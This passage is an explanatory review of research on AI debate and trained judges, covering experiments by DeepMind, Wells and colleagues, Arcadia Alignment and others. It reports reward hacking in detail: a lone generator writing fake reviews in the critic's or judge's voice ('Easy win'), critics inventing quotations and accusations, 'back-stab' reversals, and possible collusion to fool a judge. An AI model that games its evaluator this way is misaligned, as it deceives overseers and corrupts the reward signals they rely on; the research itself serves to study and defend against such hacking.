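The two-point gain is also somewhat uncertain. Kenton's team calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher than the lone agent's, but they treat every attempt as an independent sample. They acknowledge that this makes the figure overconfident, because attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. With effectively a quarter as many independent samples, the same difference would give a probability of about 93%. The calculation also doesn't fully account for variation between runs. Three of the four debate runs used different word limits and the fourth used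 a different prompt for the critic, and the team pooled them after checking that they behaved alike. Picking each run's best step may also favour debate a little, because a long plateau offers more chances for a lucky high score.

How accuracy changed after the peak probably matters more than how high the peak was. A developer who trains a model to write research plans has no true answers to compare with, so they can't tell when accuracy has peaked. If training continued too long, the lone agent would lose much of what it had gained, but these debate runs would have lost little.

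### What each player learned

The prompts call the generator Alice and the critic Bob. When trained without a critic, the generator learned to write comments in its own solutions as if they came from Bob or the judge. About 90% of its outputs contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's instructions in these runs still mentioned Bob, stating that he was not present and that Bob would win if Alice was wrong, so the generator could supply the missing review itself. Prompts that left Bob out might have made this exploit less common.

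One problem from late in training concerns a secretary who receives nine letters during the day and always types the one on top of the pile. Letter 8 has been typed by lunchtime, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The generator assumed that letter 9 always arrives after lunch and gets typed first, which gives $2^7 = 128$ orders. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 may already have been typed, or may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others. The solution also contained an invented review in which "Bob can't find flaws", several notes on how easily the judge could follow the argument, and the remark "Easy win". The judge repeated the argument approvingly and accepted the answer.

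During these runs, the judge's written responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In debate, the judge kept working through the mathematics. The generator still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but the lone agent's impersonation and other hacks did not appear late in training.

Some of the critiques worked as Irving and colleagues had hoped. In one algebra problem, the generator derived a lower limit for a quantity and assumed that the quantity could reach it. The critic pointed out that at this value, an equation that needed three positive roots had only one real root. The judge only had to check this claim instead of finding the flaw itself. After a long calculation, it agreed with the critic and rejected the solution.

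The critic also nitpicked, for example by objecting that a problem didn't specify whether its numbers were real or complex. Such objections sometimes won a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority. When the generator correctly solved a problem about logarithms, the critic accused it of contradicting itself, but the judge checked the algebra and dismissed the objection. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. One version of its prompt told it to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, while another told it to make the strongest case against every solution. The critic learned the same behaviour with both prompts because the reward for a rejection outweighed the instruction.

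In their post, Kenton and colleagues write that the critic used bold type and capitals and claimed to have found a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw", which they regard as apparent judge hacking. Debate stopped the generator's hacking but did not make the critic honest, and they would discard the critic's text.

A bluffing critic may do the generator little harm if its bluffs take about as many votes from correct solutions as from wrong ones, because comparing solutions within a group mostly cancels a loss they share. The bluffs do harm when they take more votes from correct solutions than from wrong ones, or when they work so well that every solution loses.

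Win rates may stay constant while both players improve, so Kenton's team tested for improvement by matching each generator against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. The generator improved for about the first 40% of the steps, and the critic for about the first 25%. Irving and colleagues had feared a cycle in which agents become honest, forget how to expose lies, and then start lying again because it works. Kenton's team saw no clear cycles of this kind, but they compared only checkpoints within 5% of each other, so they could easily have missed a slow one.

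### Hacking generalises more easily than mathematics

Kenton and colleagues repeated the training on a random 20% of the training problems, and the results help to explain why the lone agent hacked so readily. The agent trained on true answers learned the problems faster than with the full set but did worse on validation problems, as expected of a model that partly memorises. The agent trained on the judge's votes also generalised less well, but the gap between its reward on training problems and on new ones grew much less than it did for the agent trained on true answers.

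The full-data runs showed the same pattern, probably because pretending to be the judge can work on any problem. Kenton and colleagues conclude that even a small number of prompts on which a policy can hack the judge may have a large effect on its behaviour on other prompts. Removing most of the hackable prompts from a training set might therefore achieve little. The same reasoning applies to critics, which can make confident false accusations about any problem.

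### Weaker judges and dishonest players

Debate should matter most when the judge can't work out the answer itself. To test this, Kenton's team weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. They then compared a lone agent, the usual debate, and a debate in which the generator could reply to the critique.

The lone agent hacked the weakened judge very quickly, with lines such as "The judge is convinced". The usual debate kept the judge's MCC more stable and reached higher accuracy, and adding a rebuttal improved both further. With the rebuttal, accuracy under the weakened judge almost matched that of the usual debate under the normal judge. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, a rebuttal had not helped, probably because the critique alone was already keeping the judge's verdicts accurate.

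The arguments got worse, though. With the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed. It made up quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem. Without a rebuttal, the judge often believed it. When the generator could reply, it also used bold type, capitals and accusations. Yet the judge's short responses now dealt with the mathematics, and its verdicts improved. A plausible reason is that the generator can expose a made-up quotation in its rebuttal, which makes bluffing less useful.

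The team also told the generator to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer, and in some runs with the weakened judge they told the critic to argue for the wrong verdict. At first the generator complied, sometimes clumsily, as when it wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" in a solution. It then learned during training to ignore the instruction. Its accuracy peaked at a similar level to runs with ordinary prompts, and debate kept its advantage over the lone agent.

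Training did not correct the dishonest critic in the same way. The critic kept inventing arithmetic errors, which made the judge's verdicts worse, but the generator still improved about as much as it did against an ordinary critic. This fits the explanation that losses common to all solutions largely cancel out.

Kenton and colleagues call these instructions a relatively mild test. Solving a problem correctly is an easier way to win than hiding an error from a critic, so the reward encouraged the generator to disobey them. A model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be harder to correct. The post adds that debate gives a reliable signal only if both agents are trying to win, and that models that are already misaligned could collude to fool the judge. The DeepMind runs don't test that case, because they started from a model that the team did not expect to collude.

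### Why the critic has to learn, and why it needs a word limit

In preliminary runs, Kenton's team used existing models as critics without training them. The results were similar to or worse than those of the lone agent. They conclude that the critic has to train together with the generator.

A frozen critic combined with a frozen judge is in effect a more complicated frozen judge, so a generator can learn the pair's weaknesses. But a critic that keeps training can learn to expose a new exploit as it spreads. In their post, Kenton and colleagues suggest more generally that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward will find its flaws, unless something in training prevents it.

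The frozen critics may also have been too weak. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested debate without training and proposes that it helps when the critic can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can alone. In one comparison, debate led to better verdicts than an unopposed argument did, even though the critic and judge shared a base model. An untrained critic can therefore help a judge with a fixed set of answers, but it may not keep helping as a generator learns to get past it. Kenton and colleagues give too few details of their frozen-critic runs to show which explanation is right.

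In a separate experiment, the critic had more trouble persuading the judge of the correct verdict than recognising it. The team kept the generator fixed and trained only the critic, this time using the true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when it had to persuade the frozen judge. The team suggests that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have been too resistant to changing its verdict.

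An ordinary critic has the easier task of always arguing for rejection. In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long responses. The generator's accuracy then collapsed. When the judge rejects nearly everything, the generator has little to learn from, and the small differences in reward that remain may depend more on style than correctness.

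Kenton and colleagues think that debate training with current models and protocols leads to judge hacking by default, unless something restrains the players. In a similar experiment they discuss, the critic exploited the judge with spurious critiques even as the generator became more accurate.

The critic's advantage comes partly from moving second. The generator must write a solution that holds up against any critique, while the critic can choose its objection after reading the solution. Irving and colleagues suggested several remedies for such an imbalance, including having both agents make their statements at the same time and using a points handicap like the one in Go. They also favoured short statements, reasoning that a single sentence is unlikely to manipulate a human judge.

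Word limits restrained DeepMind's critic. With a limit of 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but the generator's accuracy stayed stable. The drawback is that 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error in a long proof, which probably matters more as the problems get harder. Nobody knows whether the same limit would work with another judge, or with a critic that can fit a better trick into fewer words.

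Changing the rules for a lone agent did not help either. Asking it to present its solution in short numbered steps, which should have made the judge's work easier, lowered peak accuracy and made hacking worse. Pairwise judging led to faster hacking.

### Slower learning or a better signal?

The debate runs differed from the lone-agent runs in more than the added critic. To keep two-player training stable, Kenton's team cut the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the model, to a quarter of its lone-agent value. They also used only about half of each batch to train the generator's solutions and the rest to train critiques. Both changes slow the generator's learning, so it will take longer to learn to hack.

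If learning is proportional to both the learning rate and the share of the batch, the generator in debate learned roughly an eighth as much per step as the lone agent. Assuming runs of equal length, a full debate run would take it only as far as the lone agent got in the first 12.5% of its run. The slowdown may be closer to fourfold, since many training algorithms rescale their updates, so that a smaller batch makes each update noisier but not much smaller. In that case, the end of a debate run would correspond to 25% of a lone-agent run. The lone agent was impersonating the judge or Bob in 90% of its outputs at 30% of its run, which is later than either point. The absence of impersonation in debate is therefore weak evidence that the critic prevented it.

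The accuracy results are better evidence that the critic did more than slow learning down. Accuracy in debate reached 74.7% and stayed near that level for the remaining 60% of the steps. If the critic had only delayed learning, accuracy would have peaked at about 72.6%, as the lone agent's did, and then started to fall. The judge also stayed more accurate while the generator became better than the lone agent ever was, which a delay alone can't explain.

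Some of the two-point gain could still come from the lower learning rate and not from the critic. Besides causing delay, smaller steps average over more examples and may let a model pick up a weak signal that larger steps would lose in the noise. The paper does not report the obvious control, a lone agent trained with the lower learning rate and half the batch for at least four to eight times as many steps.

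The same problem affects the results with the weakened judge. The solution turn received the whole batch in the lone-agent runs, about half in the usual debate, and about a third in the debate with a rebuttal. Slower learning alone would therefore explain the order of judge stability that Kenton and colleagues found. It explains less well why the debate with a rebuttal also reached the best accuracy, even though its solutions received the smallest share of the training.

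The critic probably improved the training signal, but it is unknown how much of the delay in hacking was due to it. Debate may also have only slowed the hacking. The judge's MCC declined at a similar rate in the usual debate and in the weakened-judge debate with a rebuttal, so a longer run might have ended in the same kind of decline as the lone agent's run.

It is also unclear whether the benefit extends beyond mathematics. The judge here could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself, and the critic seems to have helped mainly by keeping the judge working through the details. An essay or a research plan may contain no calculation for the critic to point the judge to, and it may be hard to tell a sound objection from a merely persuasive one. However, mathematics may have made debate harder in one respect. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a flawed argument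 can still reach the right answer, so finding a bad step wasn't enough.

For tasks without known answers, Kenton and colleagues propose measuring results with a more powerful judge that is not used in training. But the Llama policy that learned to praise its own refusals also fooled the stronger judge meant to catch it, so a debate experiment measured this way could miss the most important hacks.

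## A critic that learns to discredit correct answers

With DeepMind's normal judge, the critic's bluffs won few votes, partly because a word limit kept its critiques short. The critic was far more successful in a similar experiment by Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), which Kenton and colleagues discuss.

One model, Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, played both the generator and the critic. The questions came from the harder levels of MATH, a public set of competition problems. Wells's team used two frozen models as judges, Llama 3.1 8B, which is much weaker than the debaters, and the original Qwen model. In the two-turn protocol, the generator writes a solution and the critic replies. The four-turn protocol adds the generator's answer to the critique and a final statement from the critic, so the critic has the last word in both.

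For comparison, the team also used two generators, each trained alone. The team expected the one rewarded by the judge to set a floor for accuracy and the one rewarded using the true answers to set a ceiling.

### Better answers, worse verdicts

Accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both debate protocols finished between the floor and the ceiling. With the Qwen judge, all four versions did about equally well. That judge could classify solutions almost perfectly from the start, so a critic had little to add.

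The judges' verdicts got worse, though. In the four-turn run with the Llama judge, the share of correct verdicts fell sharply after about 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The same kind of hacking occurred with the stronger Qwen judge, but its accuracy fell more slowly and by less.

The critic used two strategies in the transcripts. In the first, which Wells's team call spurious critiques, it attacked every solution in harsh, emotive language, repeating that the solution was incomplete or fell short of a proper proof, whether or not it had a real flaw. The second, which they call a back-stab, appeared only in the four-turn protocol. The critic first agreed that "the proposal appears correct", which gave the generator nothing to rebut, and then declared in its final turn that "the proposal is INCORRECT".

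A developer without known answers could easily miss this. The judge rejects more solutions as training goes on, but it would also do so if the critic were getting better at finding real errors.

The accuracy results are preliminary because they come from a single random seed, and Wells's team had spent more effort on the debate prompts than on those for the lone generator. The team also had no run with a frozen critic, so they can't separate the effect of having a critic from the effect of training one. Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen model had nearly solved MATH before training began. They think this led Wells's team to weaken it artificially by limiting each piece of writing to 768 tokens (roughly 550 words). If so, part of the rise in accuracy may just come from the model learning to reach an answer within the limit.

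These problems matter less for the finding about the critic. The same behaviour appeared with both judges, and Wells's team expect it to occur with other models and tasks under these protocols.

### How a worse judge can still teach

The generator improved even though its judge got worse. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the generator writes eight solutions to a problem, six of them correct, and the critic's attacks lower the judge's acceptance rate from 90% to 30% for correct solutions and from 50% to 10% for wrong ones.

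| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 90% | 30% |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 50% | 10% |
| Verdicts that are right | 80% | 45% |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Average reward of a correct solution, minus the group mean | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| Average reward of a wrong solution, minus the group mean | −0.30 | −0.15 |

By the end, the judge is wrong more often than right. But it still accepts correct solutions three times as often as wrong ones, so training makes correct solutions more likely. Subtracting the group's average reward cancels the drop in reward that all the attempts share.

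In the earlier notation, where $a$ is accuracy and $t$ and $f$ are the acceptance rates for correct and wrong solutions, a correct solution has an average advantage of

$$(1 - a)(t - f)$$

and a wrong one has an advantage of $-a(t - f)$. Only the difference between $t$ and $f$ matters, not their level. In the example it falls from 0.4 to 0.2, which halves the learning signal but leaves its direction unchanged.

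Under the same formula, if the critic wins every time, as it nearly did at DeepMind without a word limit, $t$ and $f$ are both zero and the training signal disappears. The reward rule also does not prevent the signal from reversing. If the judge accepted 5% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, training would make wrong solutions more likely.

Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), a team led by the research group Arcadia Alignment, make the same point about judges in general. A generator can improve without its judge becoming more accurate, as long as the judge's verdicts remain informative on average. Wells's team suggest that a developer who only wants good solutions might therefore tolerate a dishonest critic.

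One reason for caution is that the two roles share weights, so the model keeps what it learned from writing the critic's text even when that text is discarded. The researcher David Africa warns, in a discussion of *suggestions for improving debate protocols in ai safety*, that training a model to act as an aggressive debater could "leak bad propensities" into its other behaviour. Neither Wells's team nor Kenton's reports testing for this.

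### The last word

Wells's team blame the rules, under which the critic always speaks last, gains whenever the judge rejects a solution, and never gains from being honest.

Speaking last helps partly because nobody can reply, and a back-stab wouldn't work if the generator could. Some judges may also favour whichever side they read last. In *Debatrix* (2024), GPT-4 judged debates between four teams and always picked one of the two that spoke in the second half, usually the last. The paper suggests this is because the last speaker can refute the others without being refuted.

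Not every judge has this preference. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges chose the correct side 63% of the time when it spoke first, but only 41% of the time when it spoke second. A developer who changes the speaking order to suit one judge may therefore make things worse with another.

Wells's team propose two fixes. The first is to penalize the critic heavily whenever the generator can show that a critique is spurious. But somebody has to decide whether the generator is right. If the judge decides, the penalty relies on the same judge the critic has been fooling, and the generator has a reason to call every critique spurious.

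The second repair, which Irving and colleagues also suggested, is to have both players write their final statements at the same time. But the critic could still save its attack for its final statement, and the judge would still have to read the statements one after the other.

In American policy debate, according to *suggestions for improving debate protocols in ai safety*, speakers may not introduce new arguments in the closing speeches, and the side that has to prove its case speaks last. In the discussion, Ethan Elasky, who studies debate as a safety method, suggests a similar rule for AI debates: after the first speech, a player may argue only against new material from its opponent. He also suggests letting either player give up some reward for another round, so that a generator could answer a back-stab.

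Banning new arguments would prohibit the back-stab, but the judge would still have to notice the violation and ignore the attack, which a judge swayed by emphatic language may not do. Giving the generator the last word is simpler, and some evidence suggests it helps. When Kenton's team let the generator reply to the critic under their weakened judge, both the verdicts and the generator's accuracy improved. However, a generator that speaks last could also learn to back-stab.

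Wells's team don't know whether such repairs will add up to a robust protocol or just keep exposing subtler problems. Theorists are instead trying to rule out whole classes of failure. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a protocol in which following the rules honestly is each player's best strategy whatever the other does. Under an earlier protocol, prover-estimator debate, each dishonest generator loses to some critic strategy, but that strategy may depend on the generator in a complicated way. A strategy that is best against every opponent should be easier to learn in training, because it doesn't change with the opponent. But the result is about ideal play, and it doesn't guarantee that trained models will find the honest strategy.

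### When a judge can use a critic

Even an honest critic helps only if the judge can use what it writes. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, without training any models. A strong model proposed an answer, a second copy of it acted as critic, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The critic was free to agree with the answer, unlike the critics in the training experiments.

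The baseline was consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own answer unopposed. The main measure, macro-F1, averages the judge's performance on correct and wrong answers, so a judge can't score well by accepting every answer. If 60.8% of the answers are correct, a judge that accepts them all has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of 0.38.

The first five pairings of debater and judge covered programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of logic puzzles with coloured grids. Debate raised macro-F1 by between 7 and 16 points in three pairings and had no clear effect in the other two. (The lower figure comes from a simpler prompt, which halved the gain in one pairing.) In a later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), they added three pairings on mathematics, and debate beat consultancy in two of those. These are the macro-F1 scores, along with those of a judge that saw only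 the answer:

| Task | Debater and judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
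| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

The answer-only column is the fairest comparison for a developer who would otherwise show the judge only an answer. Against that baseline, gpt-oss shows no gain on mathematics, because consultancy made the judge worse and debate only brought it back to its answer-only level. The gains on logic and the one on code remain.

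Elasky's team conclude from the first five pairings that debate helps when two conditions hold. The first is that the critic must classify answers better than the judge can alone. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic had no such advantage. The strong model was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings, so that isn't enough to make debate help.

The second condition is that the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the three successful pairings, judges that reached the right verdict had done some checking of their own in 78% to 100% of the cases reviewed. The gpt-oss judge checked for itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, apparently because it relied on the critic's opinion instead.

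The evidence for the second condition is weaker. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. The later post also reports that in the successful Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it labels correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Questions that mislead the critic are probably harder for the judge too, which explains some of the drop. But Elasky and colleagues think the judge was likely "rubber stamping" the critic's view, even though it was prompted to check.

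A judge that copies a better-informed critic will do well as long as the critic's goal is accuracy. In the three successful pairings, debate made the judge accept 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers, without making it reject noticeably more of the correct ones. In the Wells runs, training rewarded the critic only for rejection, and the main effect was more false rejections. The judge's deference to the critic could produce both results. An audit of the critic and judge before training would show whether debate can help at the start, but not whether it will still help once the critic has learned what earns reward.

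Julian Michael, who worked on the Arnesen experiment, replied to the post that a critic free to agree is less like an opponent than part of a more elaborate grader. Elasky's team accepted that their debate isn't adversarial. Michael also objected that macro-F1 might favour debate because it rewards balanced verdicts. The team responded with plain accuracy figures. Debate raised accuracy by about 11 points in both logic pairings, 7.6 in the successful code pairing, and 2.5 and 5.0 in the two mathematics pairings. It therefore still helped, but the gains were often smaller than those in macro-F1.

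### Selecting the best of many debates

Gould's team tried to separate the value of having a critic from the value of making it more persuasive. They imitated training with best-of-N selection, sampling many texts and keeping the one that does best with the judge. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some versions, 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged each debate by estimating the probability that the solution was correct.

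If $N$ solutions are ranked from 1 (lowest score) to $N$ (highest), and the generator keeps the best of $n$ random draws, the probability that it keeps the solution with rank $k$ is:

$$P(k) = \left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n$$

With 50 solutions, a single draw picks the top one 2% of the time, and the best of ten draws picks it 18% of the time. Increasing $n$, the number of draws, therefore simulates more training. For the critic, selection instead favours critiques that lower the judge's score. This method let Arcadia Alignment strengthen one player while leaving the other unchanged, which is hard to do in self-play.

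Without a critic, stronger selection raised the generator's accuracy by about 20 percentage points on logic puzzles. On programming problems, it raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy, which is judge hacking. Adding an ordinary critic reversed this and also helped on formal proofs in Lean. A rebuttal round raised accuracy further on programming problems and logic puzzles but lowered it on the proofs, where giving the generator more room to think worked better than debate.

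Selecting the most persuasive of ten critiques made almost no difference to average accuracy, but the effect varied between questions. It helped on five of the ten programming problems, which Arcadia Alignment attribute to critics that computed a counterexample. Stronger selection lowered accuracy on one problem where even the strongest critic couldn't find a counterexample.

One of the paper's examples is less reassuring than it looks. The problem is to find the average number of moves a random walk needs to visit every point of a tree with $N$ arms, each $M$ steps long, starting from the centre. The generator had guessed the formula $NM(NM + N - 1)$ from a single sample. For two arms of length one, this gives 6. When a weak critique also had 6 for this case and listed no error, the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. When a strong critique had 4 and rejected the formula,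 the judge's estimate fell to zero.

The true answer is 5, since one move reaches the end of an arm and reaching the other end takes four more on average. The formula is wrong, but both critics had miscalculated, and the persuasive critic's mistake happened to disagree with the formula. If the formula had been right, the same selection would also have favoured a miscalculation, and the judge might have rejected a correct solution.

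A follow-up to the study found that averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques improved accuracy substantially. Using the same number of critiques to find the most damaging one added little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal round. Averaging probably helps because a mistake in one critique matters less when the judge's score depends on several.

These results seem to conflict with those of Kenton's team, whose frozen critics did no better than having no critic. The amount of optimisation may explain the difference. Best-of-N selection can only choose among texts the original model already writes, and it treats every question separately, so it can't teach a generator a trick that gets past the same critic on every problem or teach a critic to back-stab. Arcadia Alignment acknowledge that actual training may favour such universal tricks, and that a trained critic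 might become useful only once the generator has started to exploit the fixed one. Their main analysis also covers just 28 questions, partly because the debaters' texts cost about $500 per question, so they can't rule out a small benefit from a stronger critic.

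## When the evaluator is trained along with the agents

Most of the judges discussed so far were frozen while the agents trained, and a policy's outputs can drift away from the kind the judge was tested on. Training the judge alongside the policy might let it correct its errors as the policy finds them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that this reduces the drift. It also warns that the judge and policy may settle into "a newly obfuscated equilibrium of reward hacking", where the hacking continues in a less visible form.

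A judge's own verdicts don't show which of them were wrong, so training it requires another source of information, such as a known answer, a program that checks results, or a stronger model. How well a trained judge keeps up with the agents probably depends mostly on how good that source is.

### A game about probabilities

Irving's debate game lets two agents break a large claim into smaller ones until the judge can check one of them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to cheat at it. Suppose a dishonest agent claims that the product of two large primes is itself prime. The agent divides the number's possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. A quick test proves that the number isn't prime, so both agents know that one of these claims is false. But to say which one, the honest agent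 would have to factor the number, which may be infeasible.

In prover-estimator debate, the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw:

1. The prover answers the question and splits its argument into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks the subclaim whose probability it thinks is most wrong, and says whether the probability is too high or too low.
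4. The prover splits that subclaim in turn, and the process repeats until a human can check the claim directly.

At the last step, the prover's reward is

$$d\,(y - p)$$

where $p$ is the estimator's probability, $y$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and $d$ is +1 if the prover said "too low" and −1 if it said "too high". The estimator gets the same amount with the sign reversed. If the estimator gave a false claim a probability of 0.9 and the prover said that was too high, the prover earns 0.9.

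Now suppose that one of ten subclaims is false and neither agent can tell which. The estimator can give each one a probability of 0.9. Any subclaim the prover picks has a 90% chance of being true, so the prover's expected reward is zero whether it says "too high" or "too low", and it gains nothing by hiding the flaw.

The earlier rounds need no human. They compare the estimator's probability for a claim with the probability that its numbers for the subclaims imply, and reward the prover for spotting a mismatch. Under certain conditions, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the prover does best by answering almost every question correctly. One condition is stability, meaning that a small change in the subclaims' probabilities must not change the conclusion much. Another is that the estimator responds almost optimally to whatever strategy the prover has adopted. (A revision in July 2026 fixed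 an error in the main theorem, which came from the original definition of stability.)

In the last round, the prover gains from the estimator's mistake only by pointing it out, whereas a policy trained against an ordinary judge gains when nobody notices the judge's mistake.

### An attempt to train both

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried this with language models on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate starts from the claim that a particular option is correct. The prover and the estimator both began as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a one-billion-parameter model, but had separate weights. An "oracle" made from much stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human. It checked each final claim several times and took a majority vote.

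The estimator learned from the oracle's labels by minimising the Brier score:

$$(y - p)^2$$

The expected score is lowest when $p$ equals the true probability, so this loss rewards calibration. An estimator that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever the labels are. The team updated the estimator at every iteration and the prover at every fifth, to give the estimator time to respond. Training ran for at most 100 iterations, so the prover received at most 20 updates. The team trained the prover with GRPO and a penalty for moving away from the original model.

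Neither the estimator nor the prover clearly learned anything. The estimator's Brier score kept fluctuating, and its accuracy stayed around 0.6. That figure means little by itself, because an estimator that called every subclaim true would reach it if 60% of them were true. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its KL divergence, which measures how far a policy has moved from its starting point, stayed almost flat. Guan and Hou write that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same.

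Their abstract reports that the agents adopted degenerate strategies, either exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or settling into uninformative play. A sample debate from a run with a 3-billion-parameter model provides some evidence of uninformative play. The subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave every one a probability near 0.5. But if training hardly changed the policies, they probably started out this way. The results don't show exploitation, since a prover that had learned to exploit the estimator would have earned positive rewards. The protocol is also supposed to teach agents to find the estimator's mistakes.

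### Is the failure structural?

Guan and Hou argue that their result reflects a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and is "not merely due to insufficient scale". Their best evidence is that models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. However, the 8-billion-parameter run lasted only 120 iterations, or 24 prover updates on the same schedule. The single agents that learned to fool their judges in earlier experiments mostly needed hundreds of steps.

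The rewards also differed from those in the theory. The estimator was trained on calibration alone, so its loss no longer equalled the prover's gain, and the prover was also rewarded for reaching correct final answers. The oracle's labels were noisy, and Guan and Hou describe the resulting rewards as only weakly correlated with correctness. A prover could fail to learn from such rewards even if the original incentives were sound.

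The paper describes two baselines, a single model that answers directly and an ordinary two-agent debate, but gives no results for either. A single 1-billion-parameter model rewarded for true answers would have been a simple, helpful control. If it had also failed to improve, the fault would probably lie with the model or the training, whereas an improvement would have made the protocol a more likely cause.

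The paper's stated limitations undercut the structural claim. The models were small, the debates were shallow, and the set-up failed to learn "even in non-adversarial settings". The experiment shows that this version of the protocol is hard to train. It provides very little evidence about whether an evaluator can keep up with an agent that learns to fool it, because the prover barely learned anything. Guan and Hou suggest training the estimator separately until it is well calibrated, and only then letting the prover learn, which would be a much better test.

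### A judge that keeps up with one policy

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results with a single policy and no opponent. The judge is a reward model that outputs only a score. It reads a maths question, the reference answer and the policy's solution, and estimates whether the solution is correct. After each batch, training updates the policy and then the reward model.

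The method updates the reward model on pairs of solutions to the same question. The policy writes the first solution, and a rule-based program, Math-Verify, confirms that its answer matches the reference answer. A language model then rewrites that solution so that it ends in a wrong answer, and Math-Verify confirms that the new answer doesn't match. The reward model learns to score the original solution above the rewritten one.

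Math-Verify suits this job because the solutions it accepts are usually correct. In a test on 1,098 solutions, it accepted 360, of which 345 were correct, a precision of 96%. It missed 204 of the 549 correct solutions, often because it couldn't read the answer's format, but these misses matter less when the program only has to supply some reliable examples.

The table gives final accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, for two small policies:

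| Reward used in training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.63% | 29.58% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.70% | 20.70% |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.55% | 34.20% |
| Cooper (reward model updated) | 58.05% | 34.88% |

With the frozen reward model, the Qwen policy's accuracy dropped from 58% to below 52% around step 120, at about the same time as its training reward jumped to nearly 1. The table suggests that accuracy kept falling. Under Cooper, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. Access to the reference answer did not protect the frozen judge from exploitation, just as it hadn't protected the GPT-4o judge in Su's runs.

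Hong and colleagues also tracked the updated reward model's accuracy on VerifyBench, a benchmark for judges, where it stayed near 89.7%. This shows that the updates did no damage, but it is weak evidence that they prevented hacking. The frozen reward model scored 89.4%, and its score would have stayed the same even after the policy had learned to fool it. Accuracy on MATH500 is more convincing evidence.

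It is less clear how the updates prevented the hacking. The wrong solutions in the training pairs are edited versions of correct ones, so the policy's own tricks never appear there labelled as wrong. The pairs may work indirectly, by making the reward model rely more on the answer and less on style, since the two solutions in a pair look alike apart from the answer. If so, the updates need to start early. The method can't build a pair for a question unless the policy has solved it correctly, so if the policy stopped solving problems, there would be no new pairs to train the reward model on.

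### Where the correct labels come from

Both experiments gave the evaluator labels from outside, so having labels can't explain why one worked and the other didn't, but the quality of the labels might. Cooper's labels come from comparing a final answer with a known one, while Guan and Hou's come from language models judging loosely worded statements about a long passage. Cooper's reward model also had an easier task and was already accurate when the policy began to train, whereas Guan and Hou's estimator had to learn from scratch during the debates.

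Cooper's need for reference answers also limits its usefulness, because a developer who has them can get almost the same result from Math-Verify without any judge. Cooper beat Math-Verify alone by only half a point on MATH500, and chance could easily produce a difference that small with eight attempts at each of the 500 problems.

Labels can also keep a critic honest without relying on a judge it may have fooled. *RLAC* (2025) trains a critic together with the generator. The critic proposes one specific criterion the answer should meet, and an external validator checks whether it does. The validator doesn't have to assess the whole answer or the critic's rhetoric, but the critic might still learn to exploit a validator that is itself a language model.

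### Training a judge without known answers

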